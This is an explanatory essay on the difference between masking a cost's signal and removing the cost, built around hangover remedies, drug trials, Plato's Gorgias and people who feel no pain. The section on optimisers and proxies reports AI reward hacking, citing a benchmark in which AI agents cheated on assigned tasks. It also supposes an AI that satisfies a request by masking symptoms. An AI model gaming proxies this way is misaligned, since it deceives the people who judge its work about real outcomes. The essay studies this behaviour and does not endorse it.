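# Masking the signal of a cost versus removing the cost

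## What is the difference between masking a cost's signal and removing the cost?

A cost here means anything bad that comes with an activity, such as liver damage from heavy drinking or a worn joint from running on a bad knee. Removing a cost means preventing or undoing the harm, while masking it means suppressing only the feeling or record that would have revealed the harm. The two often look alike from outside because the complaints stop either way. Doctors face the distinction whenever they treat a symptom, and AI safety researchers face it when a trained system scores well on a test without doing the work the test's designers wanted.

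In one thought experiment, someone asks an AI system for the pleasures of drinking without the downsides, and the system designs a pill that prevents hangovers. The pill might protect the body's tissues from alcohol, so that there is nothing to feel in the morning, or it might block the headache and nausea while leaving alcohol's other effects unchanged. Drinkers who wake up clear-headed cannot tell from how they feel whether the pill has protected their liver. If the person who made the request checks the result by asking drinkers how they feel the next day, either kind of pill will appear to work.

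Big Think's *Would You Take a Hangover Pill?* also raised this worry about a real product, an extract of the raisin tree: "What you don't feel might be more damaging than what you do."

### From exposure to report

Several steps lie between the drink and the complaint. Exposure is how much of the harmful activity someone takes on, here the number of drinks. Exposure causes damage, which is the underlying harm, whether or not anyone notices it, such as injured tissue or a fault in a computer program. Damage causes a signal, the felt or measured effect that normally reveals it, such as pain or a failed test. The signal leads to a report, which is whatever someone says or records about it, such as a pain score on a clinic's form or a user's rating of an app.

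A remedy can act at any point in this chain, and it usually changes only what comes after that point.

| Where the remedy acts | Example from drinking | What falls | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Having fewer drinks | Exposure, damage, signal, report | Nothing in the chain |
| Damage | A drug that shields or heals the liver | Damage, signal, report | Exposure |
| Signal | A painkiller for the headache | Signal, report | Exposure, damage |
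| Report | A boss who makes it plain that he does not want to hear about hangovers | Report | Exposure, damage, signal |

Removing a cost means reducing the damage itself, which makes the signal fall too, while masking it lowers only the signal or the sufferer's report of it and leaves the damage as it was. Masking the report is worse for the sufferer than masking the signal, because a painkiller at least eases the pain, while an employee who has learned to keep quiet still has both the pain and the damage.

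David Nutt of Imperial College London patented Alcosynth, a synthetic alcohol substitute that would be a remedy at the top of the chain. The Daily Beast's *The Dark Side of Hangover-Free Booze* (2016) quoted his promise of "the pleasure without damaging your liver and your heart". Nutt was describing his own product, but if he was right, drinkers would avoid a hangover because they hadn't drunk alcohol, not because something had masked the symptoms.

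The signal can also affect exposure, since someone who feels dreadful on Sunday may drink less the following Saturday. A sceptic about Alcosynth quoted in Outside magazine saw this as a benefit of hangovers: "These consequences help us moderate ourselves." A pill that stops hangovers could therefore harm the liver by leading people to drink more, even if it has no direct effect on the liver.

### A test for telling them apart

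Because of that loop, the test has to compare the damage with and without the remedy at the same level of the harmful activity. If the damage is lower with the remedy, the remedy removes at least part of the cost. If the damage is the same and only the signal or the report has dropped, the remedy masks the cost. For the pill, this means giving the same number of drinks to people who have taken it and people who haven't, then examining their livers instead of relying on their answers to questionnaires.

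How much people drink once they have the pill is a separate question, and it may matter more for the total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pill cuts the damage from each drink by 20% and that its users drink 50% more. If damage rises in proportion to drinks, their total damage is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was, so they are worse off even though each drink harms them less. If the pill only masked the damage, the same increase in drinking would raise the total to 1.5 times what it was.

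The test is to compare the result with what would have happened without the remedy. Comparing the patient before and after is not enough, because bodies heal by themselves. In *Ibuprofen versus pivmecillinam for uncomplicated urinary tract infection in women*, Vik, Bollestad and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 383 women in Norway, Sweden and Denmark to three days of either ibuprofen, a common painkiller, or pivmecillinam, an antibiotic. The capsules looked and tasted the same, and neither the women nor their doctors knew who had which. By the fourth day, 38.7% of the ibuprofen group felt cured, against 73.6% of the antibiotic group. Over four weeks, 53% of the women on ibuprofen recovered without any antibiotic. A before-and-after comparison would credit ibuprofen with all of those recoveries, even though these infections mostly clear up unaided. Seven women, all in the ibuprofen group,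 developed a kidney infection, and five of them went to hospital.

The trial only approximates this test because it had no placebo group. It compared a drug aimed mainly at the signal with a drug aimed at the damage, so it cannot show whether ibuprofen left the infections as they would have been or made some of them worse. For antibiotics, Vik and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of placebo-controlled trials in which antibiotics relieved symptoms and cleared the bacteria better than placebo, but made no significant difference to kidney infections. The ibuprofen trial's seven cases are also a small number, and the researchers chose their statistical tests for complications only after they had seen which drug each woman took.

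In this trial, women given the antibiotic felt better and had fewer complications, so judging the treatments by the women's own reports would have led to the right choice. Judging by feelings fails when masking the signal makes people feel as good as removing the cost does, or nearly as good for much less effort.

### Four cases

Either damage or its signal can be present without the other. But when an antibiotic clears the bacteria from an infected bladder, the burning stops too.

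A woman with the same infection might instead take phenazopyridine, which relieves the pain, the burning and the constant urge to urinate. The drug removes only the signal of the infection. MedlinePlus' *Phenazopyridine*, a US government drug information page, states that "it does not cure infections". The drug can also interfere with urine tests, including those for sugar, so it may disturb another signal that a doctor was relying on.

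Sometimes the damage goes away but the pain remains. A broken wrist can heal and look fine on an X-ray, yet still hurt a year later. *Clinical Diagnosis and Treatment of Chronic Pain* cites an earlier definition of chronic pain that fits this patient: pain that persists past the normal healing time and no longer serves as a warning, as acute pain does. Someone who looked only at the bone would wrongly declare the patient cured.

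Finally, a headache can occur with no injury behind it, in which case the signal is the whole cost. *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11* explains that the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases, classes pain as primary when the pain is itself the disease and as secondary when it is a symptom of another disease. *Fibromyalgia is associated with hypersensitivity but not with abnormal pain modulation* lists chronic primary headache as an example of chronic primary pain, which lasts more than three months, causes significant distress or disability, and is not better explained by another condition. A tablet that stops such a headache removes the cost rather than masking it, because no underlying problem remains.

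The standard definition of pain, reproduced in *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11*, covers experiences "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage". The word "resembling" extends the definition to pain without damage. But people can't tell from the feeling alone whether their pain comes from damage. A headache from an undiscovered illness may feel much like one with no underlying illness, and a later scan can overturn the conclusion that there was "no better explanation" for it.

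Many remedies do some of both. MedlinePlus lists brands that combine phenazopyridine with an antibiotic, so one product treats both the burning and the bacteria. Ibuprofen reduces inflammation as well as pain, and in some injuries the inflammation is part of the harm. So it is usually more useful to ask how much a remedy reduced the damage and how much it reduced the signal than to ask which kind of remedy it is. If pain drops by 90% and damage by 10%, the remedy has mostly masked the damage, though it has removed a little of it.

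### Plato's cook and doctor

The oldest clear statement of the problem is in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC that W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1925. Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that a body can seem to be in good condition without being so, and that hardly anyone but a doctor or a trainer would notice. He then says that medicine aims at the body's good condition, while cookery, which he classes as a kind of flattery, "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". Cookery passes for medicine because cooks pretend to know which foods are good for people. Socrates says "the doctor would starve to death" if he had to compete with a cook before boys over who understands wholesome food.

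Socrates' second pair is exercise and self-adornment. He says that people who can borrow beauty from dress and polish neglect the kind that comes from exercise, a point the cook's example lacks. Masking may therefore crowd out removal, since someone who already looks well has less reason to go to the gymnasium. Plato later has Socrates say that a doctor has studied the patient's nature and can explain the treatment, while a cook relies on routine and the memory of what usually results.

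Near the end, the contest becomes a trial when Socrates says he expects that, if anyone prosecutes him, he will be "like a doctor tried by a bench of children", with a cook bringing the charge. The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and gives them bitter things to drink, whereas the cook gave them plenty of everything nice. The doctor could truthfully answer that he did it all for their health, and Socrates asks how loudly the children would protest.

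The verdict depends on who is judging and what evidence they use. The children are right that the doctor's knife hurts and the cook's sweets taste good, but they can't observe what their health will be a year from now. Socrates also imagines the body judging cookery and medicine by the pleasure it got from each, and concludes that nobody could then tell healthful concoctions from tasty ones. The cook could lose with the same speech if the judges were physicians, or if the children could see how each man's customers were doing a year later.

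Plato's cook supplies pleasures, while the hangover pill takes away a pain, but this difference matters little to a jury that goes by feelings. The pain of the doctor's treatment matters more. Removing a cost can make its signal worse before making it better, and a judge who goes by feelings will then punish the removal.

One objection to the scene is that Plato assumes the doctor is right. A quack who cut and burned people to no purpose could offer the same defence, and a jury that had learned to distrust comfort would acquit him. Unpleasantness is no evidence that a treatment works, and Plato gives the children no other way to find out whether it improves health.

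### Optimisers, judges and proxies

An optimiser is anything that searches for actions that score well, or that selection has shaped to produce them, such as a person, a firm or a trained AI system. The judge is the person or procedure whose score the optimiser is trying to improve. In Plato's courtroom, the cook is an optimiser and the children are his judge. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the judge cares about, as pleasantness stands in for wholesomeness when the children judge the cook. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that judges use proxies because the real goal is often hard to specify and measure, so they choose something more measurable that seems likely to go along with it. Proxy gaming is improving the proxy without improving what it stands for. Researchers also call this reward hacking when a trained AI system does it.

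John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, found the same pattern in fields as different as monetary policy and peacock mating. They call the judge the "regulator" and the optimiser the "agent". One of their examples, in which sweetness and saltiness serve as a proxy for nutrition, resembles the cook's case in the *Gorgias*. They argue that the pattern needs neither intention nor awareness, because rewarding or selecting by the proxy is enough, so the cook would win even if he sincerely believed his puddings were good for people.

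In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials wanted fewer rats and paid one cent for each rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, and tailless rats were soon running about the city. Some people bred rats for the bounty and released them when the programme ended, and the rat population surged. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat masks the cost, because the officials' count improves while the rat is still there. Breeding rats is worse because it adds to the damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) allows for both outcomes in reward hacking, where the true quality of the work may stay the same or fall as the proxy rises.

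Masking and proxy gaming overlap but are different. Someone who takes a tablet for an ordinary headache is masking the pain but not gaming anything, since they wanted relief. Masking becomes gaming when the judge cares about the damage but relies on the signal or the report. Gaming can also happen without silencing a signal, as when a student steals the answer key. AI systems game their tasks fairly often. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current AI agents assignments with opportunities to cheat, and their overall cheating scores ranged from 11% to 78%.

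In the thought experiment, the AI system is the optimiser, the person who asked for the pill is the judge, and hangover-free mornings are the proxy. If that person only wanted to avoid the headache, a pill that blocks it fully meets the request. But if "the downsides" included harm to the liver, the same pill is a case of proxy gaming, and the person could not detect this from hangover-free mornings, however many they had.

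## What would a hangover pill leave behind?

A pill that stops hangovers might also protect the liver, depending on how far the two harms share a cause. If the same chemical made drinkers feel ill and injured their livers, a pill that got rid of it would prevent both harms. Otherwise, a pill could prevent the hangover without preventing the liver injury. Researchers know a good deal about how alcohol injures the liver, but they still disagree about what causes a hangover.

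### From ethanol to acetate

*Alcohol consumption* (Pechkovsky, Kershengoltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of research on how the body processes alcohol. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, goes mostly to the liver, where an enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic and highly reactive. A second enzyme, aldehyde dehydrogenase, quickly turns the acetaldehyde into acetate, which the body can use for energy or to make fats.

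Acetaldehyde can do harm before the second enzyme clears it. It binds to proteins, fats and DNA, which disrupts enzymes and hampers DNA repair. The immune system may then treat the altered proteins as foreign and attack them, adding to the injury.

The liver also has a backup enzyme, CYP2E1, which matters more at high alcohol levels and in people who drink regularly. It too makes acetaldehyde, but it also releases reactive oxygen species, unstable molecules that damage the fats in cells and disrupt the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. This damage is called oxidative stress. Repeated drinking makes the liver produce more CYP2E1, and the resulting oxidative stress and inflammation gradually injure the liver.

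A hangover begins when the alcohol in the blood has almost gone. In *Alcohol Hangover*, Swift and Davidson (1998) listed the possible causes: dehydration, an irritated stomach, low blood sugar, bad sleep, mild alcohol withdrawal, lingering effects of acetaldehyde, and congeners, the other active compounds in a drink. The alcohol in four drinks can make the body lose 600 to 1,000 millilitres of water. Whisky and red wine, which contain many congeners, cause worse hangovers than vodka, but pure ethanol can also cause a hangover.

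Later work has weakened the popular theory that a hangover is mostly dehydration. Scholey, Ayre and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Rapid Recovery on Alcohol Hangover Severity*, report that markers of dehydration don't appear to correlate with how bad people feel, and neither do blood sugar, electrolytes or various hormones. They cite a review that favours alcohol's breakdown products, inflammation, changes in the brain's chemical messengers and malfunctioning mitochondria as causes.

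Some evidence suggests that acetaldehyde causes hangovers, but it is weak. In large amounts, acetaldehyde causes nausea, sweating and headache, much like a hangover. However, it has usually left the blood by the time a hangover starts, and the only human study to test the link found no relationship between its peak level and the severity of the hangover. Scholey and colleagues don't rule it out, because its effects might outlast it. For inflammation, several studies found raised levels of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, during hangovers. Studies of C-reactive protein, another marker of inflammation, have produced conflicting results.

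Acetaldehyde, oxidative stress and inflammation are therefore both causes of liver injury and suspected causes of hangovers. Bad sleep and withdrawal could make a drinker miserable without contributing to the liver chemistry described above, and a remedy for them would not change that chemistry. A remedy that cleared acetaldehyde should help the liver, but it would help the hangover only if acetaldehyde contributes to hangovers.

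Some drinkers get little warning even without a pill. Verster and Berthélemy (2012) write in *Consumer Satisfaction and Efficacy of the Hangover Cure After-Effect* that about 20% of drinkers seem to be resistant to hangovers. Swift and Davidson describe a study of 43 people being treated for alcoholism in hospital. Half reported no hangover in the past year, and almost a quarter said they had never had one.

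### Blocking the symptoms

Painkillers are the most familiar hangover remedy. One of them, tolfenamic acid, stops the body from making prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. In a trial that Verster and Berthélemy cite, it reduced headache and nausea but not tiredness. They mention only the drug's effects on symptoms.

*The Effects of SJP-001 on Alcohol Hangover Severity* (Verster, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of naproxen, a painkiller, combined with fexofenadine, an antihistamine. Thirteen moderate drinkers took part in the trial, which involved four nights at a clinic. They took the combination, one of the two drugs alone or a placebo, without knowing which, and then drank the amount they said usually gave them a hangover. The researchers excluded from the analysis seven people who had no hangover after the placebo and one who had slept badly. For the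 remaining five, the average symptom score on a scale from 0 to 7 was 1.5 after the placebo and 0.8 after the combination.

That is very little evidence. Naproxen alone scored 0.7, slightly better than the combination, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant, and people had less alcohol in their breath on the naproxen nights. Sen-Jam Pharmaceutical, which is developing the drug, sponsored the trial, and two of the four authors worked there. The trial did not measure liver damage.

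A larger trial with the same result would still show only that people felt better. Blocking prostaglandins and histamine does not stop the liver from turning ethanol into acetaldehyde. The drugs might still reduce some damage, since inflammation contributes to liver injury, but a symptom score doesn't measure that.

Painkillers can also make the damage worse. Swift and Davidson warn that aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen irritate a stomach that alcohol has already inflamed. They advise against taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during a hangover because alcohol metabolism makes the drug more toxic to the liver. A drinker who takes it for a headache may feel better but do more harm to their liver than if they had put up with the pain.

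### Clearing the toxic by-products

There is better reason to think that N-acetylcysteine removes damage. The body uses it to make glutathione, an antioxidant that the liver depletes as it processes acetaldehyde. Doctors give the drug as an antidote to paracetamol overdose. Rats that received it before alcohol had less oxidative stress in their livers.

*The use of N-acetylcysteine in the prevention of hangover* (Coppersmith, Hudgins and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in people. Volunteers drank beer until they were somewhat over the American legal limit for driving, then took 600 to 1,800 milligrams of the drug, depending on how many beers they had drunk. They did the same with a placebo on another day, with the order chosen at random. Among the 49 people who finished, the median hangover score was 10 with the drug and 13 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance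 (p = 0.45). Women seemed to benefit more than men, but the researchers say a new study would have to test this.

The volunteers filled in symptom questionnaires, and nobody tested their livers. The drug could therefore have protected the liver without easing the hangover, and it would still have looked like a failure in this trial.

Scholey and colleagues took blood samples when they tested Rapid Recovery, a capsule containing the amino acid L-cysteine and vitamins B and C. Its makers propose that it helps the body clear acetaldehyde. Twenty people drank what they liked, up to a limit, in a laboratory set up as a bar. They had the same drinks on a second evening, so they drank equal amounts with the capsule and with the placebo. Blood alcohol was almost identical on the two evenings, at 0.096% and 0.097%.

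The capsule made no difference to how bad hangovers felt. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their hangovers at 3.22 with Rapid Recovery and 3.18 with the placebo. The capsule also made no difference to blood levels of C-reactive protein or gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT), an enzyme used to detect liver damage from long-term heavy drinking. Neither marker was related to how bad the hangover felt.

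The liver result cannot show whether the capsule protects the liver, because one evening's drinking did not raise GGT. In the 16 people with complete blood results, GGT averaged 27.6 units per litre before the experiment and 27.1 on the morning after drinking with the placebo. Even a capsule that protected the liver perfectly would have had no rise to prevent. To detect protection, a trial would need a marker that responds to a single evening's drinking, or a much longer period of drinking.

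Scholey and colleagues warn that an effective hangover treatment would still leave other harms of heavy drinking, such as chronic disease and injury. For example, a pill that relieves the hangover would not prevent someone from falling down the stairs while drunk.

*Effect of Theracurmin Products for Alleviating Alcohol Hangovers in Healthy Adults* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from Seoul. On each of three visits, 27 adults drank half a litre of soju, a Korean spirit. The study compared a placebo with two products containing an easily absorbed form of curcumin, a compound in turmeric. Over 15 hours, total blood alcohol was 14% lower with one product and 18% lower with the other than with the placebo, and total acetaldehyde was 26% and 31% lower. Participants also reported fewer symptoms with the products.

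If these results hold up, the products remove part of the cost, because less alcohol and less acetaldehyde reach the body's tissues. Hwang and colleagues describe the trial as randomised, but every participant took one product on the first visit, the placebo on the second and the other product on the third. Anything unusual about the second visit would look like a benefit of the products. The manufacturer supplied the products. Liver damage was not one of the outcomes.

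Most remedies on sale have no such evidence. Zijlstra, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of the United Kingdom, Australian and Japanese hangover product market*, found 19 hangover products on Amazon for Britain, 19 for Australia and 24 for Japan. They found no placebo-controlled trial showing that any of these products worked, and they cite one in which dihydromyricetin, a compound from the raisin tree, failed to reduce hangovers.

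Customers can still be very satisfied. Verster and Berthélemy asked people to take a French supplement called After-Effect on an evening when they expected to drink enough to get a hangover. The 103 people in the analysis rated their overall hangover at 2.5 out of 10 and estimated that it would have been 6.5 without the pills. About 88% agreed that the supplement had helped. But there was no placebo, everyone knew what they were taking, and the researchers excluded ten people who vomited that evening. The supplement contained milk thistle extract partly for its supposed benefits to the liver, which a questionnaire about headaches and thirst could not assess.

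### Destroying the alcohol first

A remedy could also break down alcohol in the gut, before it reaches the blood. *Single-site iron-anchored amyloid hydrogels as catalytic platforms for alcohol detoxification* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gel made for this purpose at ETH Zurich and partner institutions from milk-protein fibres with single iron atoms attached. The iron uses hydrogen peroxide to turn ethanol into acetic acid without a detectable build-up of acetaldehyde. Swallowing peroxide could injure the gut, so the gel contains gold particles that produce it from glucose.

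The iron-bearing fibres kept at least 95% of their activity after three hours in simulated stomach fluid and 84% in simulated intestinal fluid. In drunken mice, the gel reduced blood alcohol by 55.8% 300 minutes after drinking, with no extra acetaldehyde. Su and colleagues also report that it protected the liver and reduced the gut damage that comes with chronic drinking.

Other researchers have tried bacteria. *Oral Probiotic Expressing Human Ethanol Dehydrogenase Attenuates Damage* describes a probiotic that carries the human enzyme for the first step of alcohol breakdown. Mice that received it had the same blood alcohol as untreated mice for the first hour but clearly less after two hours, and they had less injury to the gut and liver. The first step produces acetaldehyde, however, so the second step matters too. In *An Orally Deliverable, Food-Compatible Lyophilized Recombinant Whole-Cell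 Catalyst for Alcohol-Associated Liver Injury*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) engineered a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to make the enzymes for both steps.

The evidence on the gel and the probiotic covers only their effects on organs, while the evidence on painkillers covers only how a drinker feels. The organ evidence comes from mice, and results in mice often fail to carry over to people.

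Even if the gel worked in people, it might disappoint someone who wanted the pleasures of drinking without the downsides, because alcohol that never reaches the blood can't make anyone tipsy. A gel that halves blood alcohol has much the same effect on the body as having fewer drinks, and drinkers who missed the usual effect could keep drinking until they felt it.

### Would people drink more?

The human trials covered single evenings, and most either fixed the amount of alcohol or asked people to drink the same amount again, so they can't show whether owning a remedy would change how much people drink.

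Zijlstra and colleagues summarise two studies that seem to conflict. In a 2017 survey of 1,837 Dutch students, the vast majority said that an effective hangover treatment would not make them drink more. A later study of young adults in the United States found that those who had ever used a hangover product drank more on a typical drinking day than those who had not, and had more alcohol-related problems and more symptoms of alcohol use disorder, the medical diagnosis that includes addiction.

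The Dutch students were predicting how they would behave with a product that did not exist, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Even if a large majority were right about themselves, a minority of heavy drinkers, whose livers are most at risk, could still drink more. The survey does show that most students did not think hangovers were what limited their drinking.

The American study concerns actual behavior, but it can't show whether the heavy drinking or the remedy came first. Heavy drinkers have more reason to buy a remedy. In a Finnish study that Swift and Davidson describe, 43.8% of the heaviest-drinking men had a hangover at least once a month, against 6.6% of the others. Jeong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Compound Containing Aldehyde Dehydrogenase Relieves the Effects of Alcohol Consumption*, go further and write that commercial remedies increase drinking among young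 adults because of their faith in the products. That may be true, but the same association would appear if heavy drinking led people to buy remedies.

Some of the researchers who consider the fear of heavier drinking unproven have a stake in the answer. David Nutt, who invented Alcosynth, and Joris Verster both helped write the Dutch survey. Verster and Andrew Scholey, who both worked on Zijlstra's paper, own stock in Sen-Jam Pharmaceutical. Their reading of the evidence may still be correct, but it would be more convincing from researchers without a commercial interest.

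A remedy might encourage risk even if it doesn't work. In 2006, Lisa Bolton, Joel Cohen and Paul Bloom published experiments on how people respond to the marketing of remedies, such as debt consolidation loans and aids for quitting smoking. Messages promoting a remedy made the risk seem more manageable and increased people's intentions to take that risk, especially among those who already had the problem. Unlike the American hangover study, these were experiments, so the researchers could attribute the change to the messages. But they measured intentions, and people may not take the risks they say they would.

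The worry about a hangover pill also assumes that hangovers make people drink less. Verster and Berthélemy cite research in which people generally did not adjust their drinking after a hangover. If that is right, a pill would remove little restraint. Some people even drink again the next morning to relieve a hangover. *The Association between Alcohol Hangover Frequency and Severity* (Verster, Slot and colleagues, 2019) describes frequent hangovers as a potential predictor of later alcohol use disorder. But hangovers could still deter some drinking, because people who have them often tend to drink a lot and might have drunk even more without them.

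Genetics offers better evidence that feeling ill can restrain drinking. Heavy drinking may lead people to buy hangover pills, but it can't affect which genes they inherit. Some people, many of them East Asian, inherit a form of aldehyde dehydrogenase that clears acetaldehyde slowly. Even moderate drinking can make them flush and feel sick, with a headache and a racing heart. In pooled studies of East Asian populations that Pechkovsky and colleagues cite, carriers' odds of alcohol use disorder were about a quarter of other people's.

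This reaction starts while the person is still drinking, whereas a hangover comes hours after the last drink, when it is too late to stop. The genetic evidence therefore shows that an immediate unpleasant effect can reduce drinking, but a delayed one may do much less. Carriers who drink despite the reaction have a much higher risk of oesophageal cancer, because they are exposed to more acetaldehyde for longer. A pill that stopped their flushing and nausea but left the acetaldehyde would remove an accurate warning of that risk.

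A direct test would give one group a working pill and another a placebo, then record how much each group drank over several months. Scholey and colleagues call for research on this question, but nobody can run such a trial until there is a pill that works.

### A worked example

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose *e* drinks in an evening give a drinker pleasure of 10*e* − *e*²/2, so that each drink adds less than the one before and any drink after the tenth reduces the total. Each drink also adds *s* to the hangover the drinker will feel the next day, measured in the same units as pleasure.

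The drinker chooses the number of drinks that maximizes pleasure minus felt hangover. At *e* drinks, a little more alcohol adds pleasure at a rate of 10 − *e* and hangover at a rate of *s*. The drinker stops when the two rates are equal, at *e* = 10 − *s*. Suppose a pill cuts *s* from 6 to 2 but does nothing for the liver, where each drink causes an unfelt harm of *h* that the drinker ignores.

| | Without the pill (*s* = 6) | With the pill (*s* = 2) |
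|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 4 | 8 |
| Pleasure | 32 | 48 |
| Total felt hangover | 24 | 16 |
| Felt net benefit | 8 | 32 |
| Unfelt harm to the liver | 4*h* | 8*h* |
| Net benefit including the liver | 8 − 4*h* | 32 − 8*h* |

The drinker has more pleasure and a milder hangover, and would recommend the pill, but the liver's exposure to alcohol has doubled. The pill leaves the drinker worse off overall only if 32 − 8*h* is less than 8 − 4*h*, meaning *h* is greater than 6. This calculation counts unfelt harm as a loss. Someone who doubts that such harm is bad in itself can read *h* as the illness it will cause later.

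A pill that only masks the hangover can still be good for the drinker. If *h* is 1, the net benefit rises from 4 to 24 even though the harm to the liver doubles. If *h* is 7, the net benefit falls from −20 to −24. The drinker's reports would be the same either way, because *h* affects neither the pleasure nor the hangover.

The extra drinks can be a mistake even when the pill is worth having. A drinker who took the pill and stayed at four drinks would have a felt hangover of 8 and a felt net benefit of 24, with no additional harm to the liver. Going from four drinks to eight adds only 8 to the felt net benefit and does another 4*h* of harm to the liver, so the extra drinks leave the drinker worse off whenever *h* is above 2. If *h* is between 2 and 6, the drinker is better off with the pill than without it, but would be better off still taking the pill and staying at four drinks.

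If the Dutch students were right about themselves, this last case describes most of them, and the pill would be a clear gain as long as it had no harmful effects of its own. But if people respond as the drinker in the model does, the pill would have to halve the harm to the liver from each drink to keep the total from rising.

The model also assumes that every drink does the same unfelt harm. CYP2E1 breaks down a larger share of the alcohol when alcohol levels are high, so the fifth to eighth drinks of an evening may well injure the liver more than the first four. In that case the pill could leave the drinker worse off even if the first few drinks did much less harm than 6 each.

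## What happens to a body when damage stops hurting?

Nobody has taken a working hangover pill for years, so its long-term effect on drinkers is guesswork. Doctors know much more about the loss of pain, because some people have never felt it, others have lost it through leprosy, and thousands of people with worn joints have tried a new kind of painkiller in randomised trials.

### People who have never felt pain

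In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described three families from northern Pakistan in which some members had never felt pain. They traced the condition to SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7. This channel helps start the electrical impulses in sensory nerves (Becker, Effraim and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons learned in translating pain knowledge into practice*). People without a working version are profoundly insensitive to pain and have no sense of smell, but their nervous systems otherwise seem normal. Their condition therefore comes close to a natural test of what happens when the pain signal disappears and little else changes.

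Woods had heard about the families through a boy who walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives to entertain crowds. By the time Woods found the boy's family, the boy had died of injuries from leaping off a roof. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which collects many cases of painlessness, includes an account of his death.

Most of the harm in such cases is less dramatic. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall described a woman they called Miss C., who had bitten off the tip of her tongue as a child and burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator. She also had damaged knees, hips and spine. Her surgeon thought this was because she never made small movements such as shifting her weight when she stood or turning over in her sleep. Most people make these adjustments without noticing. They also limp after twisting an ankle, which gives the joint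 time to recover, but Miss C. kept walking on hers.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, had a hip so worn that surgeons replaced it when she was 65, yet she reported no pain from it. Members of the Marsili family in Italy feel pain only briefly, and they still break bones and get scars. Their case suggests that brief pain is not enough to protect people, and that the lingering ache also helps by making them rest the injured part.

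Case reports have weaknesses as evidence. Doctors write up the dramatic cases, and a person who feels no pain but avoids serious injury may never see a specialist. Some of the mutations also do more than remove pain. Cameron is unusually forgetful, and people with a common mutation in one of the same genes tend to be less anxious. Either forgetfulness or low anxiety could lead to burns in the kitchen. People who have never felt pain also didn't learn from it as children, so someone who loses the ability to feel pain as an adult might fare better.

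One case shows that a signal can reach a person and still fail to protect them. *The gift nobody wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes Tanya, a girl whom the surgeon Paul Brand treated. She felt a tingling when she burned herself or bit her finger, but she rather enjoyed it. As a toddler she bit off a fingertip and painted with the blood. She soon learned that her parents would give in at once if she lifted a finger to her teeth. By 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

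### Leprosy and the missing warning

Brand spent almost twenty years in India treating people with leprosy, a bacterial disease that attacks the nerves. When he began, most doctors believed that leprosy made flesh rot and fall off. Papagiannis recounts in *Paul Brand and the myth of rotting flesh* how Brand came to doubt this. At a hospital in Chingleput, Brand met patients whose hands and feet were badly deformed, although sulphone drugs had already cured their infection. One man's clawed hand had a powerful grip, so its muscles were not wasting away. Brand also saw patients walk on open wounds and put their hands into live coals without flinching.

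He suspected that leprosy only took away the pain, and that ordinary injuries then caused the deformities. To test the idea, he persuaded a group of young patients to search their numb limbs regularly for new wounds and work out what had caused each one. They found splinters, blisters from tight shoes, small burns from hot stoves, and bites from rats that had fed on them while they slept. Once the patients began treating wounds as soon as they appeared, new deformities almost stopped.

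This is stronger evidence than the case reports because Brand changed something and watched what followed. Looking for splinters does nothing to leprosy bacteria, so if the flesh had been rotting by itself, the searches would have made little difference to how many fingers the patients lost. The searches in effect replaced pain with a slower signal that still prompted treatment before infection set in. The International Leprosy Association credits Brand with the idea that infection caused the loss of fingers and toes, which meant the loss was preventable.

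However, the test had no control group, "almost stopped" is not a measurement, and the patients were eager volunteers who also got prompt treatment. But Brand spent years documenting his results before other doctors accepted them, and he later used similar methods successfully on people whose feet were numb from diabetes. That success with a different disease makes it more likely that he was right about the cause.

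Losing pain also exposed patients to more damage. Brand once watched a patient tuck his crutches under his arm and run on a dislocated ankle, finishing near the front of the group with a triumphant smile. The end of his leg bone had broken through the skin, and small stones and twigs had lodged in the marrow. Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee. The man could run on the ankle because it was numb, though the numbness itself had not injured it.

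In an article he wrote with Yancey for *Christianity Today*, Brand admits that a career spent with people who lacked pain "has biased me on the subject". A surgeon who had spent those years with chronic pain patients might have written about pain differently.

### Warnings that patients could switch off

If numb patients were injuring themselves because they felt no pain, a machine might warn them instead. Brand spent years on a project to build what Branwen calls "pain prosthetics", gloves and socks with sensors that measured pressure and heat as the patient worked or walked. When either reached a dangerous level, the system warned the wearer.

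According to Branwen's summary of Brand's book, the patients ignored the warnings because stopping was a nuisance and carrying on got the job done. The researchers then added electric shocks, which were hard to ignore, but Brand saw patients switch the system off, do the dangerous thing, and switch it back on.

The patients understood what the device was for, since they turned it back on. They wanted its protection except when it got in their way. An example with invented numbers shows why a stronger shock would not have helped. Suppose a patient values finishing a job at 5. The job causes an injury that will do 20 units of harm later, but in the moment the patient counts only 2 of them. The shock's unpleasantness is 10, and the effort of reaching for the switch is 1. By the patient's count, switching the device off and finishing the job leaves a gain of 2, however strong the shock would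 have been.

| | No switch | With a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from finishing the job | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the shock, or of avoiding it | 10 | 1 |
| Later injury, as the patient counts it now | 2 | 2 |
| What the patient does | Stops (5 is less than 12) | Carries on (5 is more than 3) |

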